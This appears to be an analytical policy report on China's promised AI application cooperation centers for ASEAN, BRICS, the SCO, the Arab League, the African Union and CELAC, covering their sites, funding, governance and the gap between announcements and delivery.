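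A durian project in Malaysia shows how loosely companies and newspapers can use words like "order". The Chinese company Maimai led the development of an AI model that counts the fruit on a durian tree in about 3 seconds, compared with about 300 for a person. One of its managers told Xinhua that the company had signed an order with Malaysia in June 2026 for about 20,000 robots. In the same passage, Xinhua calls these "intended orders". Science and Technology Daily uses the same term but gives a figure of more than 10,000 machines. An intended order usually commits the buyer to much less than a contract does, and neither outlet reports how many robots the company has delivered.

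Many figures of this type come from the China-ASEAN Expo, a trade fair that Nanning hosts every year. At the 2026 expo, held from September 17 to 21, more than 70 companies sold over 500 products in a new "AI mall", and companies signed another 21 AI projects. The organizers said they had matched more than 8,000 pairs of buyers and sellers in advance. For the first time, they also gave ASEAN countries an area to display their own needs. One success story in Xinhua's *Beyond expo floor, AI opens new frontiers in China-ASEAN cooperation* (2026) is about a Chinese company using AI to sell to ASEAN customers. The company, from Guangxi, used AI to learn what Thai shoppers wanted from a portable fan and reported a 300% jump in sales.

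Liu Jianmin, a professor of big data and AI at Guangxi University of Finance and Economics, told Xinhua during the expo that signings and computing power cannot be the only measures of success. He said ASEAN countries differ in their digital infrastructure and number of skilled people, so success depends on whether a technology suits local industry and brings real benefits to companies and consumers. Xinhua reported that projects still had to solve problems with language, local data, industry standards, training and maintenance before they could grow beyond trials.

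Guangxi's authorities seem to share some of this concern. A 2026 call for policy research, *2026年度广西科技界智库重点课题申报指南*, asks scholars to examine the problems in the region's AI cooperation with ASEAN and how well the two sides fit each other. The results are meant to inform the building of the Nanning center.

### Who runs it, and who pays?

Guangxi runs the center, with backing from the central government. Xinhua calls it a platform through which Guangxi carries out China's national AI strategy and deepens cooperation with ASEAN. The NDRC helped launch it and set out its tasks. Hu Yu's position shows that the center has its own management, but official accounts of its work do not name the agency or company that employs him.

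They give no budget for the center either. The nearest figure is a fund of 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) that Nanning has created to develop its AI industry as a whole. It is unclear how much of the fund will go to the center or to projects in ASEAN countries. The companies presumably pay many of their own costs, since they hope to win customers.

ASEAN governments have a modest role in the center, although some descriptions suggest a larger one. VNA wrote that Guangxi and ASEAN countries had "jointly established" the center, but didn't name the countries or any agreement they had signed. KPL, the Lao state news agency, reported in *China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Center Begins Construction* (2025) that China and ASEAN members jointly announced the start of construction. Liu and Shi (2025) report in *China, ASEAN pledge to strengthen AI cooperation* that officials from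 ASEAN countries attended the meeting in Nanning. The joint announcement is a sign of political support, but it doesn't give ASEAN governments a share in owning or managing the center.

Xinhua reported that a regular mechanism for Chinese and ASEAN ministers to cooperate on AI was announced at the same meeting, while KPL reported only that one had been "proposed". Such a mechanism could give ASEAN governments some influence over what the center does. For now, their clearest influence is over the requests, since a ministry or agency can decide which of its problems to put forward.

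Guangxi also deals with ASEAN countries one at a time, and by September 2026 it had agreed to cooperate on AI with eight of the eleven. This is easier than getting all the members to agree, and it lets Guangxi begin with its neighbors. Cooperation is most advanced with Vietnam and Laos. VNA has covered the center favorably, but in one article it notes that technical standards, data security and digital governance remain difficult and calls for "balanced cooperation mechanisms".

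### Are there branches in ASEAN countries?

Guangxi's government said in September 2025 that it was setting up branches in ASEAN countries and in major Chinese cities. In April 2026, VNA reported that more branches were still expected. Xinhua's reports from the press visit that October don't mention any branches in operation.

Two projects might become branches of the center in Nanning. On February 23, 2025, Guangxi and Laos signed an agreement in Vientiane to set up a China-Laos AI Innovation Cooperation Center, which China Daily (2025) called the first AI cooperation platform that China had agreed with an ASEAN country. The Laos project began separately, because Guangxi's deputies had not yet proposed the Nanning center. The agreement shows that both sides wanted a China-Laos center, but not that it has opened. The Vietnam project is at an earlier stage. On November 26, 2025, Hanoi and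 Guangxi signed a memorandum to jointly study the development of a Vietnam-China center.

If the center had a branch in Vientiane, for example, a Lao technician with a faulty system could go there for help far more easily than to Nanning, and local staff would learn by running the branch. Without branches, the center has to rely on short visits, remote courses and the companies' own offices.

### The other ASEAN center, in Beijing

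China opened a second AI center for ASEAN, the China-ASEAN AI Industry Innovation Center, in Beijing on May 24, 2026. Its name is easily confused with the Nanning center's old name, but it belongs to a different part of the Chinese government, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). MIIT organized the opening with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry. The Beijing AI center is also separate from the older China-ASEAN center in the city, which promotes trade, education and tourism.

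ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, spoke at the opening and met MIIT's vice minister, Ke Jixin, on the same occasion, according to ASEAN. Diplomats from the ASEAN countries' embassies also attended. Kao (2026), in *Opening Remarks by H.E. Dr Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN*, tied the Beijing center to a joint ASEAN-China action plan on digital development for 2026 to 2030.

Kao said the center would display AI products for farming, health care, transportation and other fields, and train ASEAN officials, company employees and international students. He called it "exactly the kind of joint capacity-building platform we need". He also wanted it to bring together companies, research institutions and industry associations from both sides. He suggested that a planned ASEAN network on AI safety could support the work by running trials, supervised by regulators, to test whether AI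 models comply with the rules. Kao expressed these hopes on the day the center opened, so they are not evidence of what it has done since.

On paper, the two centers overlap a good deal, since both exhibit Chinese products, offer training and introduce companies to each other. The Nanning center has the stronger link to local trade and the longer list of projects, and it is the one whose name matches Xi's promise. The Beijing center is closer to the ministry that oversees China's technology industry and to the foreign embassies. Kao did not mention Nanning in his remarks or explain how the two would divide the work, so a Vietnamese ministry that wanted to train its staff might reasonably apply to either.

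## What centers exist for BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization?

China's AI center for BRICS opened in Shanghai in January 2025 and has mainly published tools for AI companies that want to expand abroad. In May 2025, China published a plan for a Shanghai Cooperation Organization center. That center had a director by June 2026, but Chinese officials had not announced a site or an opening by mid-September. Xi mentioned AI centers again at both groupings' summits that month, without saying whether he meant these two or new ones.

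### The BRICS center in Shanghai

Xi told the other BRICS leaders at their October 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia, that China had recently launched the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center. The center opened on January 3, 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, according to the city's science and technology commission in *Shanghai unveils major AI initiatives, strengthens ties with BRICS* (2025).

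The commission listed three tasks for the center: hosting an AI exhibition, training people from BRICS countries, and creating a research platform for experts from all member countries. It described BRICS as five nations, although Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE had joined a year earlier and Indonesia joined three days after the opening. It is unclear whether Shanghai had planned for the newer members.

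The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the MIIT research institute that helped open the ASEAN center in Beijing, is also heavily involved in the BRICS center. *China-BRICS AI Development & Cooperation Centre*, an entry in a United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) directory, lists CAICT's vice-president, Wei Liang, as the center's deputy director. The BRICS center therefore has its closest ties to MIIT, while the NDRC backs the Nanning center and the plan for the SCO.

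In July 2025 the center gained a committee of companies, which on the day it was formed published a guide for AI firms going abroad. The center also introduced Navigator, an AI agent that advises companies on foreign markets. Wei Kai, head of CAICT's AI research institute, said Navigator's database covered AI policies, trade-zone rules and taxes in more than 30 countries and regions, China Daily reported. Navigator is also meant to help companies assess how ready they are to operate abroad.

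A Chinese maker of medical software could use Navigator to look up Brazilian tax rules before opening an office in São Paulo. Brazilian companies could use it too. Wei Kai hoped it would become "a reliable assistant for BRICS enterprises". But it would be of little help to an Ethiopian hospital that wants to adapt an AI system to its own patients.

There is much less evidence of training or joint research. In *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for a Brazilian research center, Jiang (2026) writes that the Shanghai center aims to promote policy dialogue, technology exchange and talent development. Jiang works at Fudan University in Shanghai and is well placed to know of results, but he gives no figures for courses, graduates or joint projects.

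Jiang is more specific about other Chinese programs. Chinese experts have trained Ethiopians to use AI with CT and MRI scans, which helps local clinics identify the risk of stroke sooner. A BRICS innovation base in Xiamen, China, runs training projects in digital skills and manufacturing, and offers a scholarship. So some BRICS members receive AI training from China, but he doesn't say the Shanghai center provides it. The center may have held courses that received no publicity.

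Its UNIDO profile refers to "our member countries", which suggests that other governments have joined it, but doesn't name any of them. The profile lists one representative besides Wei Liang, under Turkmenistan, which isn't in any of the six groupings.

### The plan for an SCO center

On May 29, 2025, China invited the SCO's members to build an AI application center together, according to Xinhua's *China invites SCO member states to jointly build AI application center* (2025). China published its plan for the center at a forum in Tianjin. The plan's goals include training people, strengthening cooperation between industries and improving the sharing of open-source services.

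The NDRC and Tianjin's government hosted the forum. China also proposed closer cooperation on AI policy, technology, applications and security, according to China Daily's *China proposes multiple initiatives at SCO AI forum* (2025). Participants were to build shared datasets and collections of text in their languages. These could be useful in a country like Tajikistan, because AI developers have far less text to train models on in Tajik than in Russian or Chinese.

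The institution's full name in the plan is the China-SCO Member States AI Application Cooperation Center, which includes "application cooperation", the phrase Xi used in July 2026. The match is easy to miss because the SCO secretariat used a shorter name, without "application", in June 2026.

*Announced China-SCO Construction Plan for the AI Application Cooperation Centre*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert, an independent database of government policies, attributes the plan to China and the SCO jointly. Xinhua reports that China made the plan and invited the others, which is more likely because both hosts of the forum were Chinese government bodies. The database's timeline for the center lists only the announcement.

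Three months later, the SCO's leaders met in Tianjin and issued a statement on AI. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* gives the statement in English. The leaders agreed to connect their AI infrastructure, train specialists, share research results and encourage their banks to invest in AI. Much of this was voluntary. The statement doesn't mention the Chinese center, although China had published its plan for the center there that spring.

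### Other members' centers and programs

The AI passages of the summit's main declaration, also from September 2025, name two centers, neither of them Chinese. One is Alem.AI, an international AI center in Kazakhstan's capital, Astana. The other is a Central Asian AI center that Tajikistan wants to establish in its capital, Dushanbe. The SCO's members made no firm commitment to either. They "take note" of a proposal to use Alem.AI to encourage innovation, and they "note" the Dushanbe initiative.

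Unlike the Shanghai and Nanning centers, Alem.AI is in a partner country and under that government's control. An engineer from Kyrgyzstan could reach Astana more easily than eastern China, and could probably get by there in Russian. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, so it isn't avoiding China, but it seems to want its own center too. President Tokayev's remarks at the opening ceremony in Shanghai fit this approach.

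India has kept more distance. It is the only one of the SCO's ten members whose leader is not named in the organization's AI statement. Its absence may have little to do with AI. In the Xinhua text of the SCO's 2026 summit declaration, the same eight countries that joined China in the AI statement reaffirm their support for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. India has long declined to endorse that program, and it may have stayed out of the AI statement because that statement welcomes several Chinese initiatives.

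India set out its own position when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration supports both sharing the benefits of AI and respecting national sovereignty. According to *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on the Indian government information portal Vikaspedia, 91 countries and international organizations endorsed it. *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), published by India's national science academy, INSA, warns that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". Xi has described the problem similarly. But India may see China as one of those few countries, so agreeing about the problem doesn't commit India to a Chinese solution. Indian officials don't seem to have commented publicly on the centers.

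India is also buying its own computing power. Jiang reports that its government has put $1.25 billion into a national AI program, which buys chips from the American company Nvidia, and that the government works with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on joint laboratories. He describes India's aim as "computing sovereignty", or owning the infrastructure its AI depends on. Russia goes further and supports the development of Russian chips and AI models.

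Both countries also restrict the movement of data. Russia requires companies to store personal data in the country, and India requires strict approvals for foreign access to local data services, according to Jiang. A center in Shanghai adapting a diagnostic system for Indian hospitals might therefore be unable to bring patient records to China. Its engineers would have to work in India or send the software there, and either would need the Indian government's cooperation.

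All eleven BRICS members, counting Saudi Arabia, have a national AI strategy or policy, according to a table in Jiang (2026), part of the Fudan report *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*. That makes a BRICS center harder to design than one for countries that are just starting. India and Russia could supply teachers and software as well as students, while Ethiopia has more to gain from basic training. So far, China has set up a center itself, put "China" at the front of its name and then invited the others. China therefore doesn't need India's consent, but India and Russia have little reason to contribute.

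### The SCO summit of 2026

At the SCO summit in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, on September 1, 2026, Xi said China would build an international AI application cooperation center "oriented toward" SCO countries, according to Xinhua's full text of his remarks. As in July, he gave no site, budget or date.

In the same speech, he promised the SCO two other centers, one for ports and one for schools. Both opened within ten days. The table compares them with the AI center and a platform that opened a year earlier.

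| Chinese institution for the SCO | Site | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| Digital economy platform | Tianjin | September 2025 |
| Port economy center | Tianjin | September 3, 2026 |
| Basic education center | Beijing | September 10, 2026 |
| AI application cooperation center | Not announced | Not announced by mid-September 2026 |

Xinhua reported the opening of the port center, and its *China, SCO members deepen basic education cooperation, with AI in focus* (2026) describes the center for schools. China had evidently prepared both before Xi spoke. He said China would "found" (成立) these two, the verb he had used for WAICO in July, but "build" (建设) the AI center. This wording is consistent with the AI center being at an earlier stage.

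The AI center had probably not opened in Tianjin either. On September 4, the city's official newspaper, Tianjin Daily, celebrated Tianjin's "two platforms and two centers" for the SCO, which deal with green industry, the digital economy, vocational education and ports. The newspaper would very likely have mentioned an AI center if the city had one. *China anuncia centro de IA e 100 projetos de cooperação* (2026), from the Brazilian news site Brasil de Fato, also treated the center as one China had yet to create.

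Tianjin's digital economy platform has taken on several of the tasks in the 2025 plan. It presented its first year of work on September 15, 2026, during an SCO forum on the digital economy in Urumqi, in western China. The organizers released a multilingual dataset for training AI and a chatbot made for the SCO, Tianjin Daily reported. They also promoted a new version of openKylin, an open-source Chinese operating system that supports more than 100 languages and has user groups in countries including India, Afghanistan and Myanmar.

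The platform includes a joint laboratory, which invited foreign experts to help develop technology, write standards and train people. Companies signed agreements on projects in logistics, mapping and medicine. These accounts come from the city and don't include figures for how many people in other SCO countries have used the dataset or taken a course. Still, they show that China can carry out parts of the SCO plan before the AI center opens. The center might develop from this platform.

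In Bishkek, the SCO's members also issued a declaration that calls for the safe and responsible use of AI and stresses the importance of signing a memorandum on AI among the members. They adopted a plan for regional data centers and computing capacity, according to *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. A year earlier, the SCO's deputy secretary-general, Oleg Kopylov, told China Daily (2025) that the organization would work on connecting its members' AI and digital infrastructure.

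### The BRICS summit of 2026

On September 12, the first day of the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi told the other leaders that China had helped found WAICO and was building international AI application cooperation centers for "BRICS countries and others", according to Xinhua. He said this had created an important platform for cooperation and invited BRICS members to take part. His wording suggests that work on the centers had begun, but he didn't name the one in Shanghai, which had been open for 20 months.

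The next day he proposed five initiatives. The one on AI would create a BRICS zone for open-source AI, support joint work on large language models and offer training courses, according to Xinhua. Another would set up an alliance to train engineers and mutually recognize their qualifications. The Shanghai center's tasks already include training and joint research, so it could take on much of this work, but Xi did not say which institution would do it.

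The summit's declaration is more general. The leaders recognized that AI presents "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development, according to Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026). BRICS foreign ministers had said much the same in May, two months before Xi promised the centers, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*, an Indian report.

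The declaration did not explicitly endorse Xi's AI proposals, according to BISEP's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, a summary of a Japan Times report. The omission is weak evidence of opposition to the open-source zone, because the leaders adopted the text the day before Xi listed his five initiatives. They had plenty of time to add support for WAICO, but India, which chaired the summit, had not joined WAICO.

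### Are these the centers Xi promised?

Chinese officials have not said whether the centers Xi announced for BRICS and the SCO are the same as the earlier ones. The SCO center probably is, because the 2025 plan and Xi's speeches use the same phrase for it, and it would be odd for China to build a second center before opening the first.

The BRICS case is less certain. The Shanghai center has "development and cooperation" in its name and is close to MIIT, whereas the NDRC was behind both projects whose names match Xi's phrase. Southeast Asia already has one center under each body, so BRICS could also end up with two, unless China renames the Shanghai center.

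China takes over as BRICS chair in 2027 and will host that year's summit. Xu Feibiao, who directs a BRICS research center at a Chinese state think tank, said that Xi's proposals in New Delhi outlined the direction of China's year as chair (Xie, Zhang and Xian, 2026, *Xi concludes India visit with five initiatives for greater BRICS co-op*). The 2027 summit would be an obvious occasion to open a new BRICS center or give the one in Shanghai a larger role.

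## Where will the centers for the Arab states, Africa and Latin America be?

By December 6, 2026, China had apparently not named a site for any of these three centers, signed an agreement to build one, or opened one. The evidence is strongest for the Arab League, since neither Chinese nor Arabic reports give a location. Chinese reports name no site for Africa or Latin America either, but a government in either region may have made an offer that only its local press covered.

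China's existing centers suggest that at least some of the new ones will be in Chinese cities. The evidence for a Chinese site is strongest for the Arab states and weakest for Latin America.

### The Arab states

On August 13, four weeks after Xi's speech, Xinhua's Arabic service repeated the promise to the Arab League and the African Union in an article about what China's AI industry could offer Arab countries. The article did not name a host city.

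A China-Arab summit would be an obvious occasion to announce the center for the Arab states. The first took place in Riyadh in December 2022, and Xi said in 2024 that China would host the second in 2026. The second had probably not taken place by mid-November. Xinhua's *China-Arab cooperation deepening traditional bonds, exploring new horizons* (2026), on a meeting in Suzhou of political parties from China and all 22 Arab countries, mentions two anniversaries that fell that year but no summit. It also describes Chinese robots on display and a business dialogue with more than 200 companies, but does not mention an AI center.

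Yinchuan is the closest counterpart to Nanning for the Arab states. It is the capital of Ningxia, a northwestern region with a large Muslim population, and it hosts the China-Arab States Expo and has a center for transferring Chinese technology to Arab countries. Sun (2025) reports in *China and Arab Nations Build Technology Cooperation Bridge* that this center presented 500 technologies at the 2025 expo, in fields such as farming, environmental protection and smart manufacturing. Sun describes these technologies as complete systems that buyers can install quickly, which is close to the "application" work that Xi promised.

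On August 7, 2026, China News Service reported that Yinchuan had been approved as a national pilot zone for AI in industry, the first in northwest China. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads the program, which tests uses of AI and spreads the ones that work. The approval makes Yinchuan a stronger candidate for an Arab center, but the program concerns Chinese industry, and the center could still go elsewhere. Other Chinese cities, including Suzhou and Hangzhou, also want Arab business, so Yinchuan's claim is much less clear than Guangxi's was to the center for Southeast Asia.

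### The Arab office in Hangzhou

On September 24, 2026, the Arab Federation for Digital Economy, a body linked to the Arab League, established its China headquarters in Hangzhou, the eastern city where Alibaba is based. It did so during a trade fair. More than 200 guests from China and 19 Arab countries attended the event, where the organizers announced seven deals worth $255 million.

Little of that money is clearly for AI. Yang Yilin (2026), in *阿拉伯数字经济联盟中国区总部落户杭州 首届中阿数字对话签下2.55亿美元合作成果*, a report for a Hangzhou newspaper, describes six of the deals:

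| Deal | Value |
|---|---|
| China-Arab fund for digital industries | $100 million |
| Partnership between Al Fahim Group and the Chinese appliance maker Gree | $100 million a year |
| Arab food center | $50 million |
| Purchases for a robot project called ROVARA | $5 million |
| Arab education and training platform | Not given |
| Joint laboratory on AI for strategic decisions | Not given |

The four values add up to exactly $255 million, so the total includes nothing for the training platform or the laboratory, the two deals most relevant to AI capacity. Nearly three-fifths of the total comes from the appliance maker's partnership and the food center. The fund may invest in AI, but it could also back online shopping or payments. The total also includes statements of intent, which the companies may not carry out.

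The Hangzhou office does not appear to be the center Xi promised, although it is permanent, deals with AI and has a link to the Arab League. Neither Yang Yilin nor Xinhua, which reported on it in October, calls it an AI application cooperation center or connects it with Xi's speech. It is also the China office of an Arab federation, while Xi promised centers that China itself would build.

The office's planned work does resemble Nanning's. The office will help Chinese AI companies enter Arab markets by arranging certification, sales channels and financing. It will also help Middle Eastern companies find partners and office space in Hangzhou, and introduce Arab sovereign wealth funds to the city's digital projects. So China could later build the promised center around this office.

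Atef Helmy, who chairs the federation's general assembly, said China could help develop the next generation of the Arab digital economy, Xinhua reported. The office has so far worked mostly on trade and investment. The training platform would be more useful to an Arab health ministry that wanted to train its own AI engineers, but Yang Yilin's report doesn't give the platform's location, teachers or number of training places.

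### Africa

Xi had already promised Africa a similar center at the September 2024 summit of the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation, where he offered to build a China-Africa digital technology cooperation center and start 20 digital demonstration projects. He named no site for that center either. China could keep both promises with one institution, since AI would be an obvious part of a digital technology center's work.

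The action plan adopted at that summit covers 2025 to 2027 and predates the promise of an AI center. The next summit is due in 2027 in the Republic of the Congo. Governments usually adopt a new action plan at these summits, and they could name a host for the center in it.

The African Union's AI strategy, from 2024, also predates Xi's announcement, so it doesn't indicate where the center should go. The strategy identifies shortages of skilled people and computing resources as barriers to wider use of AI, according to China Economic Net's *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (2026). The center would need to help fill these shortages.

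The union's envoy to China, Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, asked in Hangzhou in September 2026 for cooperation in five areas, including data governance, industrial parks and digital skills, according to Xinhua's *Digital trade, AI inject new momentum into China-Africa ties* (2026). He wanted China to link its digital trade parks with Africa's industrial parks, transfer technology and help build AI that reflects African languages. He said Africa wanted to move "from generating raw data to producing processed intelligence", much as it wants to process its own minerals. Xinhua's report of his remarks does not mention the promised center.

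In November, representatives of 40 African countries met Chinese officials at an innovation forum in Wuhan, in central China. China's science ministry launched a plan there for scientific cooperation with Africa from 2026 to 2030, according to Yicai's *中非科技伙伴计划提升行动（2026-2030）正式启动* (2026). A Shanghai research institute also presented a report on uses of AI in Africa, such as detecting malaria and tuberculosis in medical images and balancing electricity supply. An application center might do this kind of work, but Yicai's account mentions no such center.

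The most concrete project is between two governments. South Africa and China are planning an AI talent center to build skills and strengthen ties with Chinese institutions, and preparatory work had begun by the end of November, according to *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre* (Whitehead, 2026). There is no evidence that the center will serve the whole African Union. South Africa also belongs to BRICS, so China could present the project as part of its work with either grouping, or with neither.

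Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, is the strongest Chinese candidate for an African center because it regularly hosts the China-Africa Economic and Trade Expo. But this is only an inference from the Nanning precedent, and Wuhan's forum shows that other cities also compete for work with Africa.

### Latin America and the Caribbean

Even less information is available about the CELAC center. On the day of Xi's speech, Xinhua published a long report from Mexico City on growing AI cooperation between China and Latin America. It mentioned the promised center in one sentence and named no city, host government or partner institution for it.

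The same report summarizes the action plan that China and CELAC's members adopted in May 2025, which runs to 2027. The plan calls for closer cooperation on digital technology, courses in digital skills and possible regular talks on e-commerce. Xinhua doesn't mention an AI center in its summary, although one would have supported the report's argument that cooperation was accelerating.

Latin America could use more investment in AI. It produces about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receives 1.12% of global AI investment, according to a United Nations index that Xinhua cites. Huawei has already built several data centers in Chile, which could also serve neighboring countries, and a Chinese team has developed an AI system that inspects power lines in Brazil's mountains and rainforests. These commercial projects don't depend on a CELAC center, but they show that China could find partners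 in the region.

Brazil might be the easiest host for China to work with. It has the largest population in CELAC, belongs to BRICS and has signed the WAICO agreement. Chile has useful infrastructure but has joined a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains. Neither country appears to have offered to host the center.

No Chinese city plays a role in trade with Latin America comparable to Nanning's in trade with Southeast Asia. Zhuhai, on the southern coast, has hosted a trade fair for Latin America and the Caribbean, but there is no sign that it has asked for an AI center.

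### In China or in the region?

The table shows the closest thing to a center for each of the three groupings. None is known to be a center that Xi promised.

| Grouping | In China | In the region |
|---|---|---|
| Arab League | Hangzhou office; technology transfer center in Yinchuan | Satellite navigation center in Tunis |
| African Union | China-Africa trade fair in Changsha | No center for the whole union; an AI talent center planned with South Africa |
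| CELAC | Trade fair in Zhuhai | Huawei data centers in Chile |

The AI centers China has already opened for ASEAN and BRICS are all in Chinese cities. Building at home is simpler because China doesn't have to agree on land, staff or taxes with a foreign government. Chinese regions also have a reason to volunteer, since a center can bring them companies and money from Beijing.

These precedents are weaker for the three remaining groupings, however, because China belongs to none of them and most of their members are thousands of kilometers away. By contrast, Nanning is a short flight from Hanoi, and China is a member of BRICS.

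China has also opened centers abroad. In 2018 it set up one in Tunis for BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, with an Arab League technology organization based there. China could do the same with AI, which would give the Arab League a clear partner institution. China could also make an agreement with a single country. In August 2025, the Chinese and Emirati weather services launched a plan for a joint center for using weather satellite data, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Initiatives Launched to Deepen China-Arab Meteorological Science and Technology Cooperation* (2025).

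The Arab center is more likely to be in China than elsewhere. The African center is only slightly more likely to be in China, because African officials want more of the work done on their continent and the planned project with South Africa could become a model. There is too little evidence to say whether the Latin American center is more likely to be in China or elsewhere.

A center in China would suit buyers looking for suppliers. A hospital director from Cairo could compare products from many Chinese companies in one trip and meet the engineers who made them. It would be less convenient for people who need regular help. São Paulo is more than 17,000 kilometers from Beijing and 11 hours behind it, so a technician there who called at 10 a.m. would reach the Chinese office at 9 p.m.

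Distance also delays remote computing. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal from São Paulo to Beijing and back would take at least 170 milliseconds, compared with the 18 milliseconds planned between Nanning and Hanoi. The longer delay hardly matters for checking yesterday's drone photographs of a power line, but could make it harder to control a machine in real time.

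Some of these problems have technical solutions. The report presented in Wuhan recommends small AI models that run on cheap devices with slow internet connections, Yicai says. A center in China could develop such models and send them to African clinics, which could run them without a constant link to China. The clinics would still need people nearby to install and repair them.

Visas could be another obstacle. Paraguay has no diplomatic relations with Beijing, so a Paraguayan official invited to a center in China would have to apply through a Chinese embassy or consulate in another country. The official could travel to a center in Brazil far more easily.

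**Access to a center in the region.** A center in Africa could employ African staff, keep data under local law and teach people who can't spend weeks abroad. In Xinhua's *AI partnership with China creates opportunities for Africa's socioeconomic dev't* (2026), an interview published two days after Xi's speech, Robert Tama Lisinge, who heads the technology division of the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, said that only 2% of African data is stored locally. He asked partners to help establish data centers where African researchers could train models. Lisinge was speaking about AI cooperation in general and did not mention the promised centers, but his request would be hard to meet with a center in Changsha.

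A site in the region would not be close to everyone, though. Dakar is about 6,000 kilometers from Addis Ababa, so Senegalese engineers might visit a center in Ethiopia only slightly more often than one in China. The host country would also gain the most jobs and experience, and its government could influence who was admitted. Someone would have to pay for electricity, computers and staff each year, which would be harder for Ethiopia than for Saudi Arabia.

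Companies can sometimes offer local training before a regional center opens. *An AI cooperation blueprint for the Global South* (Wang Xiaoyu, China Daily, 2026) reports that Huawei has opened a skills center in Saudi Arabia with the Saudi communications ministry and aims to train 25,000 people there by 2030. The center gives Saudis training close to home, but it does little for Yemen or Sudan unless it admits their citizens.

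China could combine the two approaches by developing products at a main center in a Chinese city and opening branches in partner countries to train users and handle repairs. Guangxi has announced this arrangement for ASEAN, but as of October 2026 there was no public sign that its branches had opened.

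## How do the centers fit China's wider pledge to build AI capacity?

The centers are one part of a larger Chinese promise to help developing countries build AI capacity. In the same sentence of his July 2026 speech, Xi also promised 5,000 training places and the use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system, in 30 countries. WAICO, the intergovernmental organization in Shanghai, is a separate project that may overlap with them. Broadly, the training teaches individuals, MAZU delivers one service, WAICO brings governments together, and the centers, judging by the one in Nanning, match needs in partner countries with Chinese suppliers. Xi didn't say what tasks the centers would have, and the action plan that the NDRC and other departments issued on the day of the speech doesn't mention them.

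### The documents before the speech

Shortly before announcing the package, Xi listed what China had already contributed to international work on AI, beginning with his 2023 initiative. The table shows the four documents on his list, followed by the July 2026 plan.

| Date | Document | What China undertook |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | To cooperate with developing countries and assist them |
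| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building | To help other countries build capacity, as the resolution recommends to all UN members |
| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | To help with infrastructure, uses of AI, training, data and safety |
| September 2025 | AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative | To promote the use of AI throughout the economy and society |
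| July 2026 | Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development | To cooperate in eight areas |

The 2023 initiative deals with the dangers of AI as much as with aid. In the text it submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, China (2025) urges governments to give development and security equal weight. The initiative also supported creating an international AI governance body within the UN framework, according to *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai (Yao et al., 2026).

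China proposed the UN resolution on AI capacity building, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus. Yao and colleagues count 143 countries that sponsored or co-signed it, about three-quarters of the UN's members. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so China is not legally required to spend anything. But the resolution lets Beijing present its own programs as work for the UN. China Daily (2026), for instance, describes Chinese AI workshops as a way of carrying out the resolution.

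China published its capacity-building plan nearly three months after the UN vote. An American law professor's blog, lcbackerblog (2025), quotes principles from the plan, starting with "sovereign equality" and "development orientation". These principles cover how China should treat the countries it helps, but they don't set how much help it should give.

The AI Plus initiative takes its name from a domestic program to spread AI through Chinese industries. China presented it on September 23, 2025, at a meeting on development in New York. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) opens by calling for AI to become a deep part of economic and social life. Of the four documents on Xi's list, this one most closely matches the idea of centers for AI "application". Work on the centers had already begun, though. China had published its plan for an SCO center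 that May, and officials had held the launch ceremony in Nanning five days before the New York meeting.

Yao and colleagues describe the years since 2025 as a move from principles to institutions and projects, and list the SCO plan among the regional results. They support China's approach but acknowledge that some of its platforms and projects have yet to be shown to work in practice.

Xi's list did not include the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which came out at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, a year before the NDRC's similarly named plan.

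Six weeks after the speech, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, went through the same list at a UN event in Xi'an. According to *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026), he ended it with WAICO and did not mention the centers. He was listing things that China had already done, and he also left out the training places and MAZU, so the omission doesn't suggest that the centers matter less to the ministry than the rest of the package.

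### The action plan of July 2026

The full text of the plan, which Yicai published on the day of Xi's speech, consists of eight short paragraphs, one for each area of cooperation:

1. **Data.** Build systems for sharing data safely across borders, and create collections of text in many languages.
2. **Computing power.** Link computing facilities, offer affordable computing to developing countries and run more of it on green energy.
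3. **Open source.** Share AI models and tools, and help countries adapt open models to local needs.
4. **Uses of AI.** Apply AI in science, manufacturing, health care, education, farming and government.
5. **Skills.** Train specialists jointly, agree on professional standards and certificates, and teach the public about AI.
6. **Rules and standards.** Make national AI standards compatible with one another.
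7. **Safety.** Share information about cyber threats and cooperate in emergencies.
8. **Ethics.** Protect privacy, reduce bias in algorithms and provide scientific resources for the Global South.

The plan does not mention the application cooperation centers, the 5,000 training places, MAZU or WAICO. It also has no budget, deadline or list of responsible agencies. Apart from paragraph numbers, the only number in it is 2030, in the name of the UN's development goals. It does not specify how much of the affordable computing is available or where to apply for it.

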